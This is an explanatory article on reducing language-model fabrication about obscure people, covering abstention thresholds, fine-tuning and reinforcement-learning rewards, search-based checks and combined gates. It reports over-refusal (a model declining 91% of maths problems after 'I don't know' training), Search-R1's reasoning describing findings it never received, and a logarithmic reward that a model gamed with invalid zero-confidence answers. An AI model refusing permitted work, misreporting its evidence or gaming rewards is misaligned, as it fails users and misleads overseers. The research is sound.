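Very high thresholds are also hard to verify. If one false accusation is as bad as 99 lost answers, the threshold is 0.99. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of the shown answers are right, a developer would need to check 299 of them and find no errors. Few developers will have that many labelled answers about obscure people, so the practical choice is often to withhold accusations that have no source.

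The system can set L separately for each claim in a biography, so that it gives a researcher's field at a threshold of 0.5 but withholds an alleged conviction unless it has strong evidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplify by scoring answers only as right, wrong or withheld, which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". A hedge suits a doubtful graduation year, but "I would guess that he was convicted of fraud" could do nearly as much harm as the plain statement.

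## Training models to say they do not know

Stating a penalty in the prompt gives only loose control over when a model abstains, and a software threshold works well only if the score it uses is good. Developers can instead train the model further to abstain when it would probably be wrong. They can show it example questions with the responses they want (supervised fine-tuning) or reward responses it writes itself (reinforcement learning). Either method can also teach the model to fabricate.

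### How fine-tuning can teach fabrication

Suppose a fine-tuning set includes the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County", and the model did not learn this fact in pretraining. The model can fit the example only by memorising it or by learning to produce a plausible place name.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They collected 170 answers to each question, drawn from Wikidata, and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

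The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and a version trained only on unknown facts had begun to give wrong answers about familiar entities. It correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the original model had answered reliably, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point.

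Test accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model memorised, by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set that consisted of such facts. It also fell by about 0.3 points on types of question that the training set did not include, so learning unfamiliar locations can cause errors about who founded a company.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model cannot connect questions with their answers, training teaches it to make a guess that fits the unfamiliar examples as a group, regardless of the particular question. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's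 predictions came to an even split between B and C.

The same mechanism can teach a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on random questions, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

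Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test with made-up people, which let them control what the model had learned. They taught small models the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of some of these people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions in which every fact of one kind, such as the university, was new. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people the models had already learned about, and accuracy on real-world questions fell too. Unknown facts did more harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind.

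This harm appeared after only three passes, so stopping early may protect a model less than the PaLM results suggest, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. The fine-tuned models also attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to the name and undid much of the harm. Ferrando and colleagues also saw attention to names fall when they raised an "unknown" latent, but their model then declined to answer, while the fine-tuned models still answered.

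### Labels made from the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's mistakes to decide which training examples should express doubt. The model answers every training question once. If its answer matches the reference, the researchers append "I am sure" to the reference answer. Otherwise, they append "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on both groups. Later studies often use a simpler version that replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong.

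In one variant, the labels are assigned without checking whether any answers are correct. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labelled "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning followed by a check for agreement among ten answers to each test question. They measured average precision, which is the accuracy of the top-ranked answers averaged over all cut-offs. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model trained with these labels scored 95.4, and the agreement check scored 89.4. One round of sampling before training can therefore replace sampling ten answers to every user's question.

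Gekhman and colleagues tried "I don't know" labels on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. With ordinary labels, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. This improves the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a fifth of the credit for a right one.

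Other attempts have lowered accuracy more. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which training a model to say it does not know cut its accuracy by more than a third on two sets of factual questions, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

Zhu and colleagues blame this over-refusal on two problems with the labels. First, very similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may have learned about as much about one footballer as another, but happen to get the first one's birthplace right and the second one's wrong. Training then pushes it to answer one question and decline the other.

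The other problem is that labels can become outdated during training. They record what the model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has. The model may become able to answer a question it first got wrong, while the label still trains it to decline.

To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions that it already answered well. Among the questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. Even a tiny rise counted, so far fewer answers may have changed from wrong to right. Zhu and colleagues propose doing this brief training first and discarding the low-probability questions on which the model improves. They then assign "I don't know" labels to the remaining questions on which the model is least certain. They report that this reduces over-refusal.

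Search makes the labels even less stable, because a document can supply a fact that the model lacks. *R-Tuning*'s original procedure bases the label only on the model. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) instead uses a refusal as the label when the model lacks the answer even with its retrieved documents.

### Separate rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions

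Reinforcement learning avoids most of the problem of stale labels, since the rewards depend on what the model can answer at that point in training. How often the model abstains depends on the rewards chosen. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing could then never do worse than abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" earned 0 instead, the model abstained more. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above 60%.

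In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another model grade the answers. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG without access to documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
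| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" labels | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for errors and abstentions | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 28 per hundred questions and right answers by about 1. Ordinary fine-tuning led to more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which fits the finding that training on unfamiliar answers teaches models to fabricate. The last two rows use the same training method with different rewards for abstaining, which is good evidence that the reward matters. When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the model stopped abstaining altogether.

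With retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with documents. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
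|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The last two columns give the points per hundred questions when a wrong answer loses L points. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure of success sets L at 1, the penalty that this reward implies. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, only the reward of 0.5, of the three tested, scores higher than always abstaining. A developer therefore has to choose L before training.

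They also tried a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. Adding this to the three-part reward lowered the average score over four question sets from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched what the model knew, a problem that also affects supervised training.

Long biographies are harder to reward because there is usually no reference answer to compare them with. Developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to rate responses, but it may have as little information about an obscure person as the model it rates. Kang and colleagues found that overly high ratings did more harm than overly low ones. They trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar material. Training with these reward models produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than training with standard ones.

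### When the penalty cancels out

GRPO, the algorithm used for TruthRL, has the same weakness that may have limited Terven and colleagues' training: if every response in a group is an answer, the size of the penalty makes no difference. It gives a response with reward r the following score:

score = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0. If every response in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, −L. All the scores are then zero whatever the value of L, so the model learns nothing about abstaining.

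If the group has no abstentions but a share q of its answers are right, the mean is q − (1 − q)L. A right answer is above the mean by (1 − q)(1 + L), a wrong one is below it by q(1 + L), and the standard deviation is (1 + L)√(q(1 − q)). The factor 1 + L cancels, leaving

score of a right answer = √((1 − q)/q)

score of a wrong answer = −√(q/(1 − q)).

If two of eight answers are right, the normalized advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, whether the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1 or 100. If an abstention replaces one of the six wrong answers, its advantage is 0.44 when L is 1 and 0.90 when L is 3.

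Groups that contain both answers and abstentions can be rare. If a model abstains on a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no abstention. If it abstains 15% of the time, 27% contain none. The original Llama model abstained on about 15% of the CRAG questions without documents, which probably helped TruthRL work. A model that almost never abstains may first need supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" responses.

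### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating an accurate confidence, which leaves the threshold to software. Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward, RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

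If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it can reward a wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With natural logarithms, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.30 when p is 0.2. If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, the reward is 0, which is higher whenever p is below about 0.65.

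The researchers saw this on a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic reward, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. With the squared penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but takes the confidence from both the reasoning and the answer.

A developer can change L without retraining the model, which is an advantage over TruthRL. The reward never favours abstaining, because even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected value. The system therefore still needs a threshold. Calibration on the training questions may also fail to carry over to more obscure names, as happened with calibration after training.

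### Training for reasoning

Many recent models learn to write out their reasoning through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how this training affects abstention. It combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have answers that nobody knows, that depend on opinion or that may have changed since training. Others contain a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or do not make clear what the user wants.

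Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response abstains, which can mean saying "I don't know", pointing out a problem with the question, or answering only part of it. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, they would shrink differences between models but not create them. The main measure is how often a model abstains on questions that call for it.

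Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where they often made up the missing information. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but left abstention the same or lowered it, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers.

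The reward used in reinforcement learning is a likely cause of reduced abstention. In Tülu 3, a model family with published checkpoints from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly increased abstention. Reinforcement learning on answers that software could check then reduced it. *TruthRL* also supports this explanation, since its model stopped abstaining when abstentions earned the same reward as errors.

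AbstentionBench has no category for obscure facts, and results on how reasoning affects answers about unfamiliar entities are mixed. More reasoning reduced fabrication for one model in *PhantomBench*. In the *HalluHard* tests, it made GPT-5.2 abstain more, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. Reasoning cannot recover a birthday that a model never learned, but it could still help if the model recalls nothing about the name and its training rewarded it for saying so. The differences between companies' models may therefore depend more on what training rewarded than on the amount of reasoning, though none of these tests checked this.

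Software can also monitor a model's reasoning for expressions of doubt. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are more common when a mathematics problem lacks necessary information. Every 250 tokens, the software measures how often these phrases appear and stops the reasoning if their frequency exceeds a limit. The system can then abstain or ask the user for more information.

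One version uses only answerable questions to set the limit, by the same logic as conformal abstention. It guarantees that the software will stop the model on at most a chosen share of similar new questions, such as 5%. This worked especially well for mathematics. But Xie and colleagues tested it on mathematical and scientific questions with missing or unclear information, and a model guessing a birthday may not produce the same phrases.

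### Familiar entities and new kinds of question

Training on one kind of question can cause refusals on another. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of them. After training with "I don't know" labels, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG also cut the share solved, to 16.3%, so the labels may not be the only cause of the drop. After training with TruthRL, the model solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

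TruthRL also generalized fairly well to other factual questions. On Natural Questions without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers stayed at about 44%. Qwen 2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 27.7% to 23.5%, while its wrong answers fell from 60.1% to 25.0%. Neither result shows which entities the models stopped answering questions about, so the refusals could mainly involve obscure people or include some familiar ones.

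Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with their method declined 96% to 99% of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 1% to 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training data did not come from these questions, so the tendency to decline clearly carried over to new questions. But the test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. On factual questions from subject areas left out of training, the method raised average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

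## Checking names and claims against outside sources, and combining checks

Training can teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong, but this doesn't give the model facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday. A search can sometimes find them. A full outside check has three steps: finding out whether the entity exists, working out which person or thing with that name the user means, and looking for a source for each claim in the answer.

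Two examples show how these steps can fail. In the first, a volcano website introduces Dr. Elena Vasquez, who does not exist, as an expert who spent three months on the rim of the volcano Nyiragongo. In the second, which is hypothetical, a real village doctor has the same name as a famous footballer.

### Does the entity exist?

An existence check works best when there is a complete register to consult. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected the software packages that five recent models named in 199,840 responses and looked them up in the live registries PyPI and npm. Web addresses are just as easy to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that software can test whether an address exists without judging any text.

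Checking a register can still give misleading results. A medical code may be missing from the US release of SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts, because it is outdated or belongs to a nonstandard extension, so *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) separates such codes from pure fabrications. A listed name may also be unsafe: at least 23 of the package names that models suggested had previously hosted malware.

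No register covers everyone. Wikidata had about 118 million entries in August 2025, but Robertson and colleagues warn that it under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics. The village doctor is almost certainly not in Wikidata. *PhantomBench* counted a phrase as nonexistent if it never appeared in a huge body of text, and under that rule the doctor could also be classed as invented.

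An empty search is some evidence that a person doesn't exist, but how much depends on how well documented such people usually are. Suppose 5% of the names users ask about are invented, and a search finds nothing for 90% of those. If it also finds nothing for 5% of real people, an empty result means a 49% chance that the person is invented. For real village doctors, a search might find nothing 60% of the time, and the chance that the person is invented drops to about 7%. The system should say that it found no information, which is true whether or not the person exists, rather than say that the person doesn't exist.

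The name Elena Vasquez is an example of the opposite error. Language models often choose the same few names when asked to make up an expert, and people publish the results. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked one version of Claude for 30 biographies of fictional experts, and about two-thirds of its responses used the name Elena Vasquez. They then found the name on staff pages, in customer testimonials and on academic papers.

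On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, they found 1,655 records attributed to two journals that don't exist. Each record had a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use to find papers. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A system that treats a web page or a DOI as proof of existence would accept her as real.

Brzozowski and Chung note that real people called Elena Vasquez certainly exist, so the check has to cover the name together with the field and the institution. Their evidence that the expert is invented is partly that they found nobody of that name working in the stated field at the stated place. Other clues support this, such as one clinic's staff portraits, which came from a stock photography site.

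### Which person does the user mean?

Robertson and colleagues reduce confusion between namesakes by putting dates in their questions, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)". Users rarely do this, so a system has to compare whatever details they give, such as a profession or a village, with each candidate that a search returns.

The search may not return the right candidate. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested small models that used a search tool to match names with Wikipedia entries. The first search found the right entry only 6% to 15% of the time when it matched keywords, and 25% to 40% when it compared meanings. A second search was the most likely to succeed, and later ones helped much less. If the person has no entry, every candidate is wrong, so the system must be able to reject them all.

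A system could also ask which person the user means, but models seldom do. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The models declined to answer directly, or asked for clarification, on 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it. A search that returns a clear answer about one Georgia probably makes the ambiguity harder to notice.

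For the same reason, results about a namesake can look like support. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, had a model judge whether retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. However, passages pass this test if they offer a plausible answer, even if it is false. If the user gives only the doctor's name and asks for a birthday, the footballer's biography passes the test.

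The name Elena Vasquez passes this step easily. One website presents her as a logician at MIT and another as a social worker at a clinic. A program would treat these as different people who share a name, and if a question mentions volcanoes, it would select the page about the volcano expert.

### Does a source support each claim?

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a checker has to grade them separately. FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into single facts and measures the share that a source supports. SAFE, from 2024, looks for the evidence with a search engine. A checker of this kind works in four stages:

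1. Split each sentence into single claims. "She trained in Naples and joined the institute in 2012" becomes two.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with the person's name.
3. Search for the claim.
4. Grade it as supported, contradicted or not found.

To grade a biography, Robertson and colleagues take a known fact from Wikidata and use a small, fast model to judge whether the biography states it. If that model doesn't find the fact, a larger language model checks, and if the two contradict each other, a further prompt decides the result. This procedure agreed with human judgement 87.74% of the time. It only checks facts chosen in advance, though, so it would miss an invented prison sentence.

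To test their labels, Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into passages from Wikipedia and had Claude 4 Sonnet check them with web search. It caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. At those rates, in a biography with 4 false claims and 16 true ones, it would flag about 3 of the false claims and 3 of the true ones. The subjects all had at least one good page to check against, and accuracy is probably lower for people who have none.

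Cost grows with the number of claims. Kale (2025) reports in *Look It Up*, whose latest experiments date from August 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches for their built-in tools. One search for each of 30 claims would cost 30 cents, plus the cost of the model that reads the results. A newspaper could easily afford this to check a profile, but it would be expensive for a free chatbot.

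With the doctor, the main difficulty is how to treat claims graded "not found". Counting them as false, as Obeso and colleagues did, will flag most true statements about him, while accepting them will also let in any invented detail that nobody has written about. Measuring accuracy on well-documented people doesn't resolve this, because the evidence about him is missing. A system can keep the three grades separate and withhold unconfirmed claims only where an error would do serious harm.

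The claim that Elena Vasquez camped at Nyiragongo gets the grade "supported" because a page states it. Counting pages would not help much, because the same models can write any number of them. A source that somebody else controls, such as a university's own staff list, is a better check. Records sometimes contain signs that they are false. The Zenodo papers listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the organisation that registers the DOIs had recorded 99% of them in March and April 2026.

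### When to search

Mallen and colleagues, who created the PopQA questions, proposed in 2023 that a system should search only when an entity's popularity is below a threshold. Models can already answer many questions about popular entities correctly without searching, and a search can bring in misleading text. This rule would correctly trigger a search for the volcano expert, who has no measurable popularity. It could fail for the doctor if the system looks up his name and gets the footballer's popularity.

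Later methods use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to search. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the model drafts an answer and calls the search tool if the draft is uncertain. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) measures uncertainty about entities between steps of the model's reasoning, which is especially good at picking out entities that appear in fewer than 100 documents. It reports 25% to 27% fewer searches than Search-R1, a model trained to search, and answers that match the reference answers slightly better. But uncertainty does not trigger a search when the model confidently guesses "Polish" from the sound of a name.

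Many commercial models now decide whether to search. Kale tested four of them on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and answered none of the rest correctly. Overall, they answered 61% to 71% correctly. Words such as "currently" are a strong hint that a search is needed, and models may well skip more searches when a question has no such hint, such as one about a doctor's birthplace.

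A simple program did better than letting the model decide whether to search. It searched Google every time and gave the model a summary of the top two results, which raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%. Skipped searches explain only part of the difference. GPT-5 improved by about 20 percentage points but had skipped the search on only 8% of the questions. Kale's annotators reviewed wrong answers that followed a search and attributed most of them to badly worded queries or poor sources. The models had misused good evidence in only 7% to 16% of cases.

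### When a search finds nothing useful

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none of them is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied how models react to this. They took a searchable copy of Wikipedia and deleted every passage that could answer any of their 557 questions. Sometimes the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, and sometimes it reported that it had found nothing reliable. The table shows how often each model abstained on the 257 questions from Natural Questions, one of the two question sets.

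| Model | Ordinary search | Ordinary search, with a prompt to answer "unknown" if evidence is lacking | Tool reports no reliable results | Same report, plus advice to search again or answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 15% | 20% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 25% | 34% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 21% | 3% | 5% |
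| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

With ordinary search, the models gave many wrong answers, 65% of which copied words from an irrelevant passage. Placing a warning above the passages made little difference, but replacing the passages with a clear report worked very well for the Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. Search-R1 kept answering, and in 72% of its wrong answers after such a report, its reasoning described findings it had not received. Its training rewarded only correct answers, so answering "unknown" earned no reward.

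Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead, which sometimes works. When the tool reported no results, Opus still answered 46% of the Natural Questions correctly and got about the same share wrong. But these questions come from Wikipedia articles that the model has probably read. If it answered questions about the village doctor from memory, nearly all of its answers would be fabricated.

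The reports in this test were always accurate, because the researchers knew which passages they had deleted. A real tool has to detect a failed search itself. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors with Qwen3 8B. One detector scores how well each passage matches the query. When set to allow false reports on about 10% of answerable questions, it caught 46% of the failed searches in one question set and 61% in the other. A stricter language-model judge caught 61% and 71%, but also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

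Xie and colleagues found a smaller effect of search on abstention in a broader test. Half of their 1,188 questions were answerable, and the other half were unanswerable because of a false premise, an unknown answer or missing context. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. For the other eight models, abstention fell from about 53% to 50%, a small loss relative to the gain in correct answers.

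The kind of text a search returned mattered much more. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved passages indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all the passages seemed to support an answer. Passages of the first kind are rare because people write about what they know and don't publish pages explaining, for example, that a particular volcano expert doesn't exist.

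Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention from 50% to 63% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71% to 70%. Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem raised abstention by less than four points, probably because the search ranked them too low.

Irrelevant passages can also raise confidence. If a model reads the same footballer's biography before each of ten attempts, all ten will probably give the footballer's birthday, and a score based on agreement will be high. Kale reports that stated confidence became less well calibrated with search and attributes this to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5's reported calibration error of 0.17. GPT-5 answered 90.7% of those questions correctly with search, so overconfidence could account for an error of at most 0.093. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to account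 for irrelevant and contradictory passages when they state their confidence.

Some systems cannot search, for instance because they run offline or may not send a patient's name to an outside service, but they can still question the model indirectly. The study of reference hallucinations cites work by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had made up but accurate ones for real references. Like other checks on agreement between answers, this one will miss any invention that the model repeats.

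### Combining two checks

Since each check misses something, a developer may want to use two. Suppose each catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of right answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Both checks miss a fabrication with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and a right answer passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Both flag the same fabrication with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the same right answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The last two columns assume 1,000 answers, of which 300 are fabrications.

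| The system withholds an answer if | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Fabrications shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single check flags it | 80% | 10% | 60 | 70 |
| either of two checks flags it | 96% | 19% | 12 | 133 |
| both checks flag it | 64% | 1% | 108 | 7 |

Moving from "both" to one check and moving from one check to "either" each stop 48 more fabrications and lose 63 more right answers. A single check is therefore never better than both of the other rules. "Either" is best if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 63/48, or about 1.3, times the credit for a right answer, and "both" is best if it is less.

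The gain is much smaller when both checks miss the same fabrications. Suppose neither can detect 15% of fabrications, such as those that a misleading web page supports. To catch 80% overall, each must catch about 94% of the rest. Together they catch nearly all of the rest, or about 85% of all fabrications, compared with 96% for independent checks. If false alarms remain independent, the second check stops 14 more fabrications but still blocks 63 right answers, so it is worth adding only if the penalty is above about 4.5.

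Two checks can also raise false alarms on the same answers. Suppose a tenth of the right answers concern obscure people, and each check wrongly flags 55% of these but only 5% of the others. Each check then has an overall false-alarm rate of 10%, but both flag 3.3% of right answers, rather than the 1% expected if their false alarms were independent. More than nine in ten of these joint false alarms concern obscure people. Requiring two checks to agree therefore protects answers about obscure people, such as the doctor, less than the average suggests.

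A second language model can provide another check, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first. The package study found 104 names that all five models invented. Another model might approve one of these names, whereas a registry lookup would catch any that nobody has registered. Search and signals inside the model may also share a weakness in the case of the volcano expert, because a model trained on her web pages could come to recognise her name.

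Joren and colleagues tested a method that decides when to abstain using both the model's confidence and whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. Abstaining whenever the passages were insufficient would discard many correct answers, because strong models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in those cases. Using both signals raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

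### An instruction to abstain combined with a gate

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combined an instruction in the prompt with a gate, software that can block the model's answer. The gate uses three measures, each between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is how closely the answer matches the one the model gives to a reworded question, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

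1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55,

which means that the three measures must add up to at least 1.35 for the user to see it.

The study compared four conditions: no safeguard, the instruction alone, the gate alone, and both together, where either one could make the system abstain. The main test had only 50 questions, ten of them answerable from the supplied text. The other forty had no relevant text, conflicting sources, text on the right topic without the answer, or a demand for a confident answer without enough information to support one. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model handled correctly, by answering or abstaining as it should. All three models are several years old.

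| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Instruction | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Gate | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Both | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The paper concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. Its results don't support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the instruction alone, those models already gave no answers they should have withheld. Adding the gate helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, which improved from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question. The gate alone blocked none of the ten answerable questions, but with so few questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

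The gate did worst when sources conflicted. In 7 of 10 such cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each picked one side and repeated it consistently. The chosen answer's words also appeared in the supplied text, so all three measures were fairly high. This is the shared blind spot from the arithmetic above, and it could also occur if a search returned pages about both the doctor and the footballer. The instruction caught all of these cases for the two stronger models.

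A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions when told to do so if evidence was lacking, while the gate made it abstain on all 100. This is the best evidence that a gate can help a model that follows instructions poorly. But C is always zero without text, so A and P alone had to reach 1.35 out of a possible 2. The gate would probably also block many correct answers from memory, which the test could not detect because it counted every answer as an error.

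The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, which the paper describes as justified in medicine, law or finance but not in casual conversation. The paper also suggests adding a check for contradictions between sources. That might catch an answer that mixes the doctor's life with the footballer's, but it would not catch an invented expert whose only web page is consistent.
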